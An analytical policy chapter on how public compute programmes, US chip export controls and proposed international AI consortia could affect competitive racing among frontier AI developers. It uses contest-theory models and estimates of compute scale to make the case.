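### US chip export controls as a reverse test

AI has had one large change in access to compute, and it made access less equal. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips used for frontier AI, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. If more equal access makes both sides race harder, restricting compute for the side that is behind should make both ease off.

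#### How Chinese developers responded

Chinese developers almost certainly use less compute than they would like. David Feith notes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Domestic chip supply can't make up the shortfall soon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

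But they did not give up. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits the results to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training data generated by computers. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security says American companies use ever more compute to push the frontier, while Chinese companies short of chips aim for cheaper and less capable models.

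The main response thus seems to have been a change of method. A contest model with compute as the only input can't capture this, because its laggard can't spend money on anything else. A laggard that learns to get twice as much from each chip has in effect halved the price of compute, which undoes part of the restriction. By the same logic, a laggard that receives public compute may work less on efficiency, so the grant could narrow the gap by less than its size suggests.

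*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites some evidence from a different industry, a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents ([see note below]).

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of companies that make chips. The export controls reduced foreign competition in Chinese chipmakers' home market, which increased the prize they were competing for. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic firms will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. The chipmakers' extra spending is weak evidence of how AI developers respond, because the controls made AI developers' main input scarcer.

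Better evidence on individual firms may be coming. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compare Chinese firms under US controls with similar firms not subject to them, before and after the controls began. They note that little evidence exists so far. However, they study financial performance, which is not a direct measure of effort in an AI race.

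#### Whether American developers eased off

No study isolates the American response to the controls. Frontier training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, with no obvious slowdown since they began. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that a leader relaxes when its rival weakens, because the commercial prize for leading in AI grew enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first broad controls. In the cost model, a prize 56 percent larger would offset the whole predicted fall in the leader's effort, from 25 units to 16. American companies also race each other, and the controls did not weaken those rivals.

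The Chinese side of the comparison has problems too. In written testimony to a congressional committee on China, Kyle Chan attributes Chinese firms' focus on efficiency to several causes besides the controls, including much less access to capital and Beijing's priorities. The firms also stockpiled chips and rented computing power through the cloud, so the controls were looser in practice than on paper. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing performance, and the controls may have made supercomputer owners more secretive.

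Partly reversing the export controls would more directly test the effect of levelling access to compute. CSIS reports that the Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's second-most powerful AI chip, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. But if chips were scarce, sales on that scale could raise prices for American developers, and any change in their spending would then reflect both higher prices and a stronger rival.

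## National public compute programmes, their size and their rules

National compute programmes are tiny compared with the chip sales that China might receive, and most of their users are scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a case in which China is sold three million H200 chips in one year, about 550 times the number of chips in Britain's most powerful public AI computer. The effect of national programmes on the AI race depends on how many chips they have, who may use them and for what.

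### The United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, who contribute computing time, data, models and teaching tools, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the private partners. The pilot connected just over 400 research teams and educators with these resources in its first 18 months, and about 900 within two and a half years.

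In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the winner's announcement, describes the award as $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. This matches NSF's call for proposals, which offered up to $35 million for up to five years. Some accounts wrongly give $35 million as the annual budget.

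NSF ruled out spending the money on computing hardware or research projects, so it pays for things like a national web portal, training and user support. The hardware comes from partners and from separate awards. One of these awards, described in *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities* (Bruch, 2024), was $5.3 million for 34 servers, each with four Nvidia H100 chips. That is about $39,000 for each of the 136 chips, including the rest of the server.

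In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs. At the same price per chip, that would buy about 2,600 H100s, but the hubs also have to train staff and provide data. NSF went ahead with the operations centre without waiting for the CREATE AI Act, the Senate bill that would write NAIRR into law, but the centre's funding depends on NSF's priorities and on whether money is available.

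NAIRR serves American researchers and educators, and what a team gets depends on which partner's resource it uses. If 50 teams shared the 136 new chips in San Diego equally, each would have fewer than three. One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security, and trust", but this is a topic for its users to research. The operations centre will set security requirements for users, but these are different from checks on whether a model they train could be dangerous.

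### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two main machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. In October 2026, Zenith in Cambridge replaced Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel chips. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the upgrade would make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful.

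The UK government plans to spend over £1 billion on expanding AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Under its stated principle of "Inclusivity, but not equality", anyone eligible may apply, but officials will concentrate capacity on the most ambitious projects. Two public bodies get guaranteed allotments. The AI Security Institute uses its share to test models for dangerous abilities, and the Sovereign AI Unit passes compute to British companies and projects it sponsors.

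Everyone else applies through one of several routes. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the national research funder UKRI, describes the smallest, Gateway, which offers academics, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU hours to use within three months. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work. Users may do fundamental research, feasibility studies, industrial research or early product development. UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and may choose partly by lottery within the upper two, giving first-time users priority in the top tier.

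UKRI's reviewers ask whether a project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and how it fits government priorities. None of these questions is about whether the resulting system could do harm. UKRI also expects users to guard against security risks when working with foreign partners.

For early product development, businesses must also cover part of the project's costs themselves. Free compute can make up at most 45 percent of a small firm's project costs and 25 percent of a large firm's. If UKRI values a grant at £20,000, the small firm needs a project costing at least £44,400, of which it pays £24,400. The large firm needs a project costing at least £80,000 and pays £60,000. This matters for contest theory because it puts Gateway somewhere between a free allotment and a discount, although a firm could meet the condition with salaries it was going to pay anyway.

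#### From the national total to one user's share

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year if they all ran constantly. In its first year the machine served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users. That allows an average of at most 47,700 hours per project, equivalent to 5.4 chips running all year, or about 11,900 hours per user, equivalent to 1.4 chips.

Allotments vary widely around that average. The table combines the Gateway figure with those in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and in a UKRI call for the largest projects. The last column gives the number of chips that would use up each allotment if run continuously.

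| Route | GPU hours | Time allowed | Chips running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized firms | up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| Largest projects | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | 46 to 228 |

UKRI set aside 8 million hours for the largest projects, enough for eight at the maximum allocation. That is about a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in six months, so a few teams get far more than the average.

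### The European Union and India

The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It oversees 19 AI factories, supercomputing centres that help researchers and companies use AI. Small firms and start-ups get support there for free. In 2025, EuroHPC's entry-level allotment for industry was 5,000 GPU hours and the next tier went up to 50,000, with a separate route for larger requests.

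The second tier, AI gigafactories, doesn't exist yet. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a minimum of 75,000 advanced chips for a moderate-sized site and 100,000 for a large one, measured in H100 equivalents. JUPITER in Germany, the benchmark for the largest existing AI factory, has about 24,000. Agence Europe reports that up to four projects can start smaller, with a first-phase minimum of about 25,000 chips.

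Governments would pay for only part of the EU's planned AI gigafactories. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts EU and national funding at up to €10 billion and private investment at €20 billion or more, for up to seven sites. Industry-led consortia would build and run the sites, and public authorities would buy a guaranteed share of the computing time. If that share matched the public third of the funding, authorities could allot the equivalent of about 33,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Users would include researchers, public authorities and companies of all sizes.

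EuroHPC calls a gigafactory a place for "secure and trustworthy AI", but most of the detailed conditions concern who controls the facility and its data. An organisation under European control must lead each consortium, and data must stay in the EU, out of reach of foreign courts and governments. Software platforms must also comply with EU law. These rules do more to protect users from foreign interference than to prevent harm from the AI they build.

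The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months, but the timetable is already slipping. It first moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026. Then, in early November, it gave one of the two groups of bids until February 2027 so that all the countries could finish approving their budgets.

India mostly subsidises the rental of chips from private data centres. It does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. By late 2025 the programme's pool had more than 38,000 chips of various types, and start-ups, researchers and public bodies could rent them for an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Some companies received large allocations, including Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, which got 4,096 H100s to build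 an Indian language model. Using that many chips for six months would come to about 18 million GPU hours, 18 times the largest British grant.

India's discount is more likely than Britain's free grants to intensify the AI race, because companies have to buy compute to benefit from the discount. This assumes that the discount's users are competing in the race.

### The programmes beside the frontier

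Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents makes it easier to compare these programmes with the leading companies. Each chip in Isambard-AI is roughly one H100 equivalent. The British government states its 2030 target in exaFLOPS, or billions of billions of calculations a second, and plans to go from 21 in 2025 to 420. Isambard-AI accounts for essentially all of the 21, so 420 would be about 110,000 H100 equivalents. The true figure could be lower, because newer chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, and officials could meet the target with fewer chips by counting those calculations instead.

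A leading company's compute is harder to measure, but it can be roughly estimated from spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 equivalent costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $10 billion buys 4 billion hours, or about 1.8 million H100 equivalents running continuously for the quarter. At $4 an hour, it buys more than a million.

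The UK government mentions AI campuses that will each exceed one gigawatt of electrical power. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more computation with the same power.

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, but we can estimate one from the growth rate. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020, took about $3\times10^{23}$ calculations to train. By Epoch AI's estimate, frontier training compute has since grown about 10,000-fold, which gives $3\times10^{27}$. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40 percent of that, so

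$$\frac{3\times10^{27}}{0.4\times10^{15}\times3{,}600}\approx 2\text{ billion GPU hours}$$

To finish in six months, a developer would need about 475,000 H100 equivalents.

| | H100 equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|
| NAIRR's 2024 addition in San Diego | 136 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 |
| One full-size EU gigafactory (planned) | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Britain's AIRR in 2030 (planned) | 110,000 |
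| A frontier training run in late 2026, spread over six months | 475,000 |
| All seven EU gigafactories at full size (planned) | 525,000 to 700,000 |
| One private campus of one gigawatt | 700,000 |
| Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.8 million |

The table leaves out India's 38,000 chips because many are weaker than an H100. Several of these figures could easily be off by a factor of two, but the gaps are much larger than that. Isambard-AI would need more than 40 years to complete the training run on its own. If companies build all seven gigafactories at the minimum sizes, together they would be about as large as one private campus.

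### Whether anyone crosses the entry threshold

A newcomer affects a race only if it has enough compute to compete, and no standard research grant provides close to that much. Britain's largest grant is about 1/2,000 of the compute estimated for the frontier training run, and a Gateway grant is about 1/200,000. Even Sarvam's allotment is less than 1 percent. Competing also takes more compute than the final training run alone, because developers use most of their compute for experiments.

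DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, which came close to the best American models at the end of 2024, took only 2.8 million GPU hours. Britain's largest grant provides more than a third of that total, and Sarvam's allotment is six times that total. So a skilled team could use public compute to build a very good model by the standards of two years ago. Selling such a model could still cut into the leaders' profits, as AMD did to Intel's. But the team wouldn't threaten to reach the next frontier first, which is what makes a leader speed up in the contest models.

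Of these programmes, only the gigafactories are designed for frontier training. A site with 100,000 H100 equivalents could supply about 440 million GPU hours in six months, a fifth of the compute for a frontier run in late 2026. But the first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a site that opens at the end of 2028 could supply less than 1 percent of the compute for a frontier run. If growth slows to a doubling each year, it could supply about 5 percent. A single developer would need the whole site to reach either figure, but EuroHPC wants many users to share it.

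A European developer that already had billions of euros of private money could use a gigafactory to add to its own compute. It might then buy less compute elsewhere or, if it was short of funds, use the larger total to race harder. This seems the most plausible way for a national or European programme to directly strengthen a frontier competitor. Otherwise the programmes mainly support research, teaching and smaller firms, so the predictions about subsidised laggards don't apply to most of their users.

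Britain's Sovereign AI Unit comes closest to selecting the users those predictions apply to. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* asked applicants to show that they had done frontier AI research and were held back by a lack of compute rather than expertise. Free compute would add to such a developer's effort instead of replacing compute it would have bought, so these criteria are almost ideal for drawing new contestants into the race. The programme has had little chance to draw them in, because all of Isambard-AI amounts to about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's estimated compute.

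### Indirect routes into the race

Public compute could also affect the race through people and ideas. The programmes' small size is less reassuring here, because a student who learns to train models on eight chips can later work for a company that has a million.

NSF lists training the AI workforce among NAIRR's main goals, and Isambard-AI had thousands of users in its first year. Some people trained on these systems will join frontier developers. The leading companies can usually pay the most, so a larger supply of trained people might help them more than it helps those behind. It could also lower salaries, leaving more money for chips. But someone who has learned to test models for faults might take that skill to a company's safety team. Nobody seems to have measured how many users of public compute go to frontier companies or what they do there.

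If an academic publishes a way to get twice as much from each chip and every developer adopts it, the ratio between the leader and the laggard stays the same, and so do their chances of winning. In the basic contest model, they also buy as much compute as before. But everyone's AI models improve, so the frontier moves faster. This wouldn't count as extra effort on any of the four measures of racing, though the chance of disaster might rise if safety research didn't keep up. Public compute also supports some of that safety research. For example, the share reserved for the AI Security Institute doesn't simply replace compute that a developer would have bought.

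Start-ups are a stated aim of all these programmes. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the research "leads to the start-ups, products, services and discovery that drive our economy". Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' frontier models rather than training their own, which makes them customers of the leading developers. In the contest model, developers' effort rises in proportion to the prize, so start-ups that enlarge the market for frontier models give the leaders a reason to buy more compute. The programmes' share of that market is probably too small for this to matter much today.

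Public orders also compete with private ones for chips. The planned gigafactory investment of about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) is spread over several years, while the UK government puts the largest cloud companies' spending on compute infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. When chips are scarce, public demand might raise prices a little for everyone, which would slightly reduce the total amount of compute in the race. Over a longer period, public orders could instead lower prices by giving chipmakers such as AMD the income to compete with Nvidia.

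Governments may have more influence through land and electricity. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On* reports five AI Growth Zones, areas where the state helps private companies build data centres. The government wants at least one zone to exceed a gigawatt by 2030, which would make it several times larger than the whole of AIRR. Private companies own the chips in these zones and decide who uses them, so this isn't public compute. The capacity also goes to companies that can afford to build there, so it is more likely to strengthen the leaders than to make competitors equal.

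### What the evaluations measured

Britain has the most detailed evaluation. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, describes the baseline study that the consultancy London Economics published through the government in November 2026. It covers AIRR's setup and first period of operation. The consultants praised how quickly the machines went into service, and found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. The great majority of surveyed users thought access was worth the time it took to get, and about two-fifths said access had led to an innovation, product or service.

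These findings about a research service are useful, but they rely heavily on users' own reports. Users who got free compute have little reason to criticise it, and they may not know what they would have achieved without it. A product that a company would have built anyway with rented chips shouldn't count as a result of the programme.

A companion report estimates that Britain's investments in AI compute return £6 for every pound of public money. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) gave a higher figure, £8.30, for an older machine that serves science in general. Neither figure measures the effect on the AI race, because a programme could earn a high return by helping hospitals or by bringing a new competitor into frontier AI, and these would affect the race very differently. DSIT (2025), then Britain's science ministry,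 paid about £214,000 for a way to quantify the benefits of AI compute, but the brief did not cover effects on the race.

Salmon also reports a study by another consultancy, Technopolis, which estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of Britain's demand for advanced compute. Academics get just under a third of their compute from these programmes, while companies make heavy use of commercial cloud services. This suggests that crowding out is more likely among companies, because they have commercial cloud use to cut back on. But Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents people who already use the national machines, so the true share may be well below 15 percent.

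American officials have mainly published counts, such as NSF's figure of more than 800 research projects and Bruch's of about 900 research teams and educators. The operations centre must define measures of success and will have a performance review after two years, so better evidence may follow.

The published findings described here include no estimate of how public compute affects the pace of private developers. At the programmes' present size, any effect on frontier companies would be almost impossible to detect against the companies' own growth. Studying the recipients would be easier. Because UKRI sometimes chooses among similarly rated Gateway applications by lottery, researchers could compare the firms that won with those that lost. If the winners later rented less from cloud companies than the losers did, public compute would be replacing private purchases, whereas if they rented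 more, it would be drawing private money in. This comparison could test two of the main predictions of contest theory, though on small firms.

### Too small, or too dependent on suppliers?

The complaint that these programmes are too small has some official support. The UK government's roadmap describes the public machines before AIRR as routinely oversubscribed, and expects public infrastructure to supply only a small share of the country's compute. London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity at first, but that demand was starting to reach the limit as the Sovereign AI Unit allocated more computing time. Supercomputers also age quickly. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking within a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

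Defenders can reply that most users never wanted to train a frontier model. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told his university that demand for the machine "was pent up", and its users work on subjects from dementia to dairy farming. Whether such research goes ahead can depend on access to a few dozen chips. Existing programmes have also been too small to set off the racing reactions that contest theory predicts. A programme large enough to satisfy people who want a public rival to the leading companies would be large enough to set them off.

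NAIRR relies on private partners for part of what it offers, and some of them are frontier developers or their main suppliers. These companies can support academics, but they would have little reason to keep contributing if NAIRR began to equip serious rivals. So NAIRR is unlikely to make competition at the frontier more equal while it depends on their voluntary support.

In Europe, the worry is about foreign control. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but urges EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it chooses who will build them. EuroHPC partly meets this demand by requiring a European-controlled organisation to lead each consortium, but that doesn't change where the chips come from. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories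 call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware, although consortia may reserve some orders for European start-ups. European-owned gigafactories could therefore still lose access to American chips if Washington restricted sales.

Buying from several companies reduces reliance on any one of them. The UK government requires this for AIRR, and Zenith uses AMD chips while Isambard-AI uses Nvidia's. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, programs written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, generally run on Zenith without changes. But one of the standard tools for starting large jobs works only within a single server of eight chips, so teams that need more chips have to use another method.

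## International consortia and the record of shared nuclear technology

Even with the largest planned public programmes, a mid-sized country is unlikely to reach the frontier alone. Governments could pool their compute instead, and proposals for this follow three designs. In a shared facility, members use the same machines but keep competing with each other. A joint developer replaces its members' own projects. A club combines its members' resources to compete with countries outside it. Many proposals mix these designs, and a project that ends rivalry among its members can intensify their rivalry with outsiders.

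### Shared facilities

Users of EuroHPC's supercomputer network run separate projects on the same machines. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Canada is joining the network.

In contest theory, a shared compute facility makes its members more equal competitors. As with free compute in a single country, a developer with plenty of money uses the shared machines in place of time it would have bought, while one short of money races harder. Pooling can also lower the price of compute, because one large order costs less per unit than several small ones. If two equal developers in the raffle-like contest for a prize of 100 pay 0.8 per unit instead of 1, their total effort rises from 50 to 62.5.

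People often call these schemes a "CERN for AI". At the real CERN, physicists from many universities share an accelerator and publish what they find. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (formerly ICFG), proposes two tracks. One would fund outside researchers, much as a shared facility does. The other would go further by hiring in-house teams to turn promising research into advanced AI systems, which would add a developer to the race. The first members would be European countries and partners such as Canada.

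The blueprint's estimated cost is €30 to €35 billion over three years, roughly what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in one year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. So far, the EU has set up the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute for AI research that started in November 2025 with €107 million (ERA Portal Austria, 2025), about 1/300 of the blueprint's cost. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

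European commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the strategy behind RAISE as a step towards a CERN for AI. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel replied that the strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". He wanted the EU to choose between giving academics compute, funding ambitious outside projects and building a true frontier lab. Of these options, only a frontier lab would clearly add a competitor to the AI race.

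### Joint developers

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the purest example of a joint developer. *Taking control* (2023) presents it as an alternative to a race between corporations. MAGIC would aim to build the safest models rather than the most powerful, and would move to more capable systems only after showing that the existing ones were safe.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations outside MAGIC. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track how much compute their customers use. The limit seemed reasonable in 2023, but frontier runs are now about 3,000 times larger. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its full speed would reach the limit in about 700,000 hours, so Britain's largest research grant, a million GPU hours, could be enough for a banned run. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over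 time, as better algorithms get more out of each calculation. A generous national research resource could therefore conflict with a strict consortium.

#### Why a partial merger is hard to arrange

A joint developer reduces the number of competitors. Suppose four equal developers compete for a prize of 100, each paying 1 per unit of compute. The table shows what happens as some of them merge, assuming the merged developer is no more efficient than the others.

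| Developers left | Effort by each | Total effort | Merged developer's profit | Its members' combined profit before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | – | – |
| 3 (two merge) | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| 2 (three merge) | 25 | 50 | 25 | 18.8 |
| 1 (all merge) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100 | 25 |

Each merger lowers total effort, but the remaining developers each try harder until only one is left. A consortium that merges most developers but leaves out one strong rival could therefore speed up progress at the frontier.

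Developers also have a weak incentive to join a consortium, because each would like one to exist but would prefer to stay outside it. Two developers that merge earn less together than they did apart, while those that stay out nearly double their profit. If three merge, the fourth earns 25, which is a quarter of the prize and four times what it earned before. It would get the same from an equal share in a merger of all four.

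A consortium therefore has to make staying out unattractive. MAGIC's members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to sign. Forethought's proposal would give outside countries that stopped training frontier models a share of the project's equity, cheap but restricted access to its models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that kept training frontier models would lose all trade in AI.

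#### The Intelsat-style project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites, is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. Its reason is that people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce, rather than for science or war.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. To stop the United States from taking over the project, leaders in every founding country would have a switch that could shut down its data centres.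 Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights.

Members of this project would develop AI jointly, and everyone else would be left out. Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder. If China stayed out, the project would end the race between American companies but not the race between countries, in which one side would now have more money. Forethought published the plan in January 2026 as work in progress, and its author doesn't currently intend to pursue the research further. MAGIC also remains a proposal, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside its political feasibility.

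### Clubs that compete with outsiders

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI industries, to build frontier models together. They reason that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so it makes sense to share that cost. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

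The club would start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues counted about 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. They expected the EU's gigafactories by 2027, which now looks too early. They projected that the leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028. Anthropic spent almost half that in one quarter of 2026, although its figure includes running costs.

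Abecassis and colleagues reply that the club needn't match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which built fairly competitive models for less money. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have long worked for American companies.

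Others are more sceptical. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI, from chips to finished products. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that real independence requires competing at the frontier, which middle powers have failed for years to get near. He notes that even xAI, an American developer close to the frontier, now rents its compute to Anthropic.

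#### How the leader responds to a club

A leader facing one rival tries harder as that rival grows, then eases off when the rival becomes overwhelming. Its response to a club also depends on who else is in the race. The table compares two races for a prize of 100 at a price of 1 per unit, one in which a leader faces a laggard that can afford only 4 units and one in which two equal leaders already compete. In both, the club uses a fixed amount of publicly funded compute.

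| Club's compute | Single leader's effort | Total effort | Each of two equal leaders' effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 28.3 | 24.9 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 37.4 | 24.3 | 58.5 |
| 25 | 24.9 | 53.9 | 21.7 | 68.3 |
| 50 | 19.5 | 73.5 | 15.5 | 80.9 |

A small club prompts a leader with a comfortable lead to work harder, but it hardly affects two leaders who are already racing each other. In both cases, total effort rises with the club's size.

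The race between countries resembles the single-leader race, since the United States had 4.7 times China's compute in October 2025. On that scale, the other G7 countries' entire stock would come to about 1.2 units, and the leader would increase its effort from 16 units to 17.6. The club would need more than 60 units, nearly four times what the leader started with, to push the leader back below 16. The race between companies is closer to the one with two equal leaders, and the club would barely affect them.

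Europe is building a much smaller consortium. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a public-private European Future AI Lab, which should open in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, enough to cover about 11 days of Anthropic's spending. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, sees the deal to combine Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, both private companies, as part of a wider push for AI systems that don't depend on the United States or China.

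A club that included the leader would widen the leader's advantage instead of narrowing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a club, an American-led partnership of allies modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft with one lead contractor and subcontractors in several countries. The discouragement effect suggests that a rival far behind would then spend less, though the models with safety choices allow for a hostile rival gambling.

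### Sharing results instead of machines

Gan gives the clearest account of why sharing discoveries could calm a race that sharing machines would not. His model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs have equal compute, which doubles every six months. Each uses 5 percent of its compute for safety work and divides the rest between capability research and customers.

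A lab that does more capability research reaches the end sooner, but it also passes through each dangerous stage with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them hoped to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and the odds between any two labs depend on how far apart they finish:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{\kappa(T_2-T_1)}$$

Here $T$ is the month a lab finishes, and $\kappa$, which Gan sets at 0.075, is how much each month of lead matters.

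A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where hazard means the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the whole period. $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains $N$ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, a third when there are three labs. The second term is the pull of the prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent and a prize share of one half, the terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent in total.

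If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, no lab could gain on another by hurrying, and the labs would weigh the full danger. They would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
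| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A race with fewer labs is slower, which supports the case for a joint developer. These figures assume that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. Gan also calculated cases in which each lab adds its own danger, and in all of them total risk still rose with each added lab.

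#### Why equal machines don't help

Gan's three labs already have equal compute, yet they race at full speed because equal compute doesn't stop any of them from getting ahead.

If one lab raises the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 60 percent, Gan's formula for arrival dates has it finishing in 17 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent. If every lab publishes its capability findings at once, the extra research speeds up all three labs equally, so they all finish about 11 days earlier and each still has a one-in-three chance of winning. The lab then shares in all the danger from its extra research without improving its chance of winning. Labs that publish everything therefore slow to the same pace as under the common rule, with a takeoff period of 69 months.

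Late or partial publication would revive some of the competition. With a six-month delay, the leading lab could keep a lead of up to six months, which would multiply its odds against a rival by almost 1.6. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read published findings without publishing their own.

A shared facility would thus calm a race between its members only if they had a strict duty to publish both their work there and their private research. A joint developer avoids the problem because all its members work on the same model.

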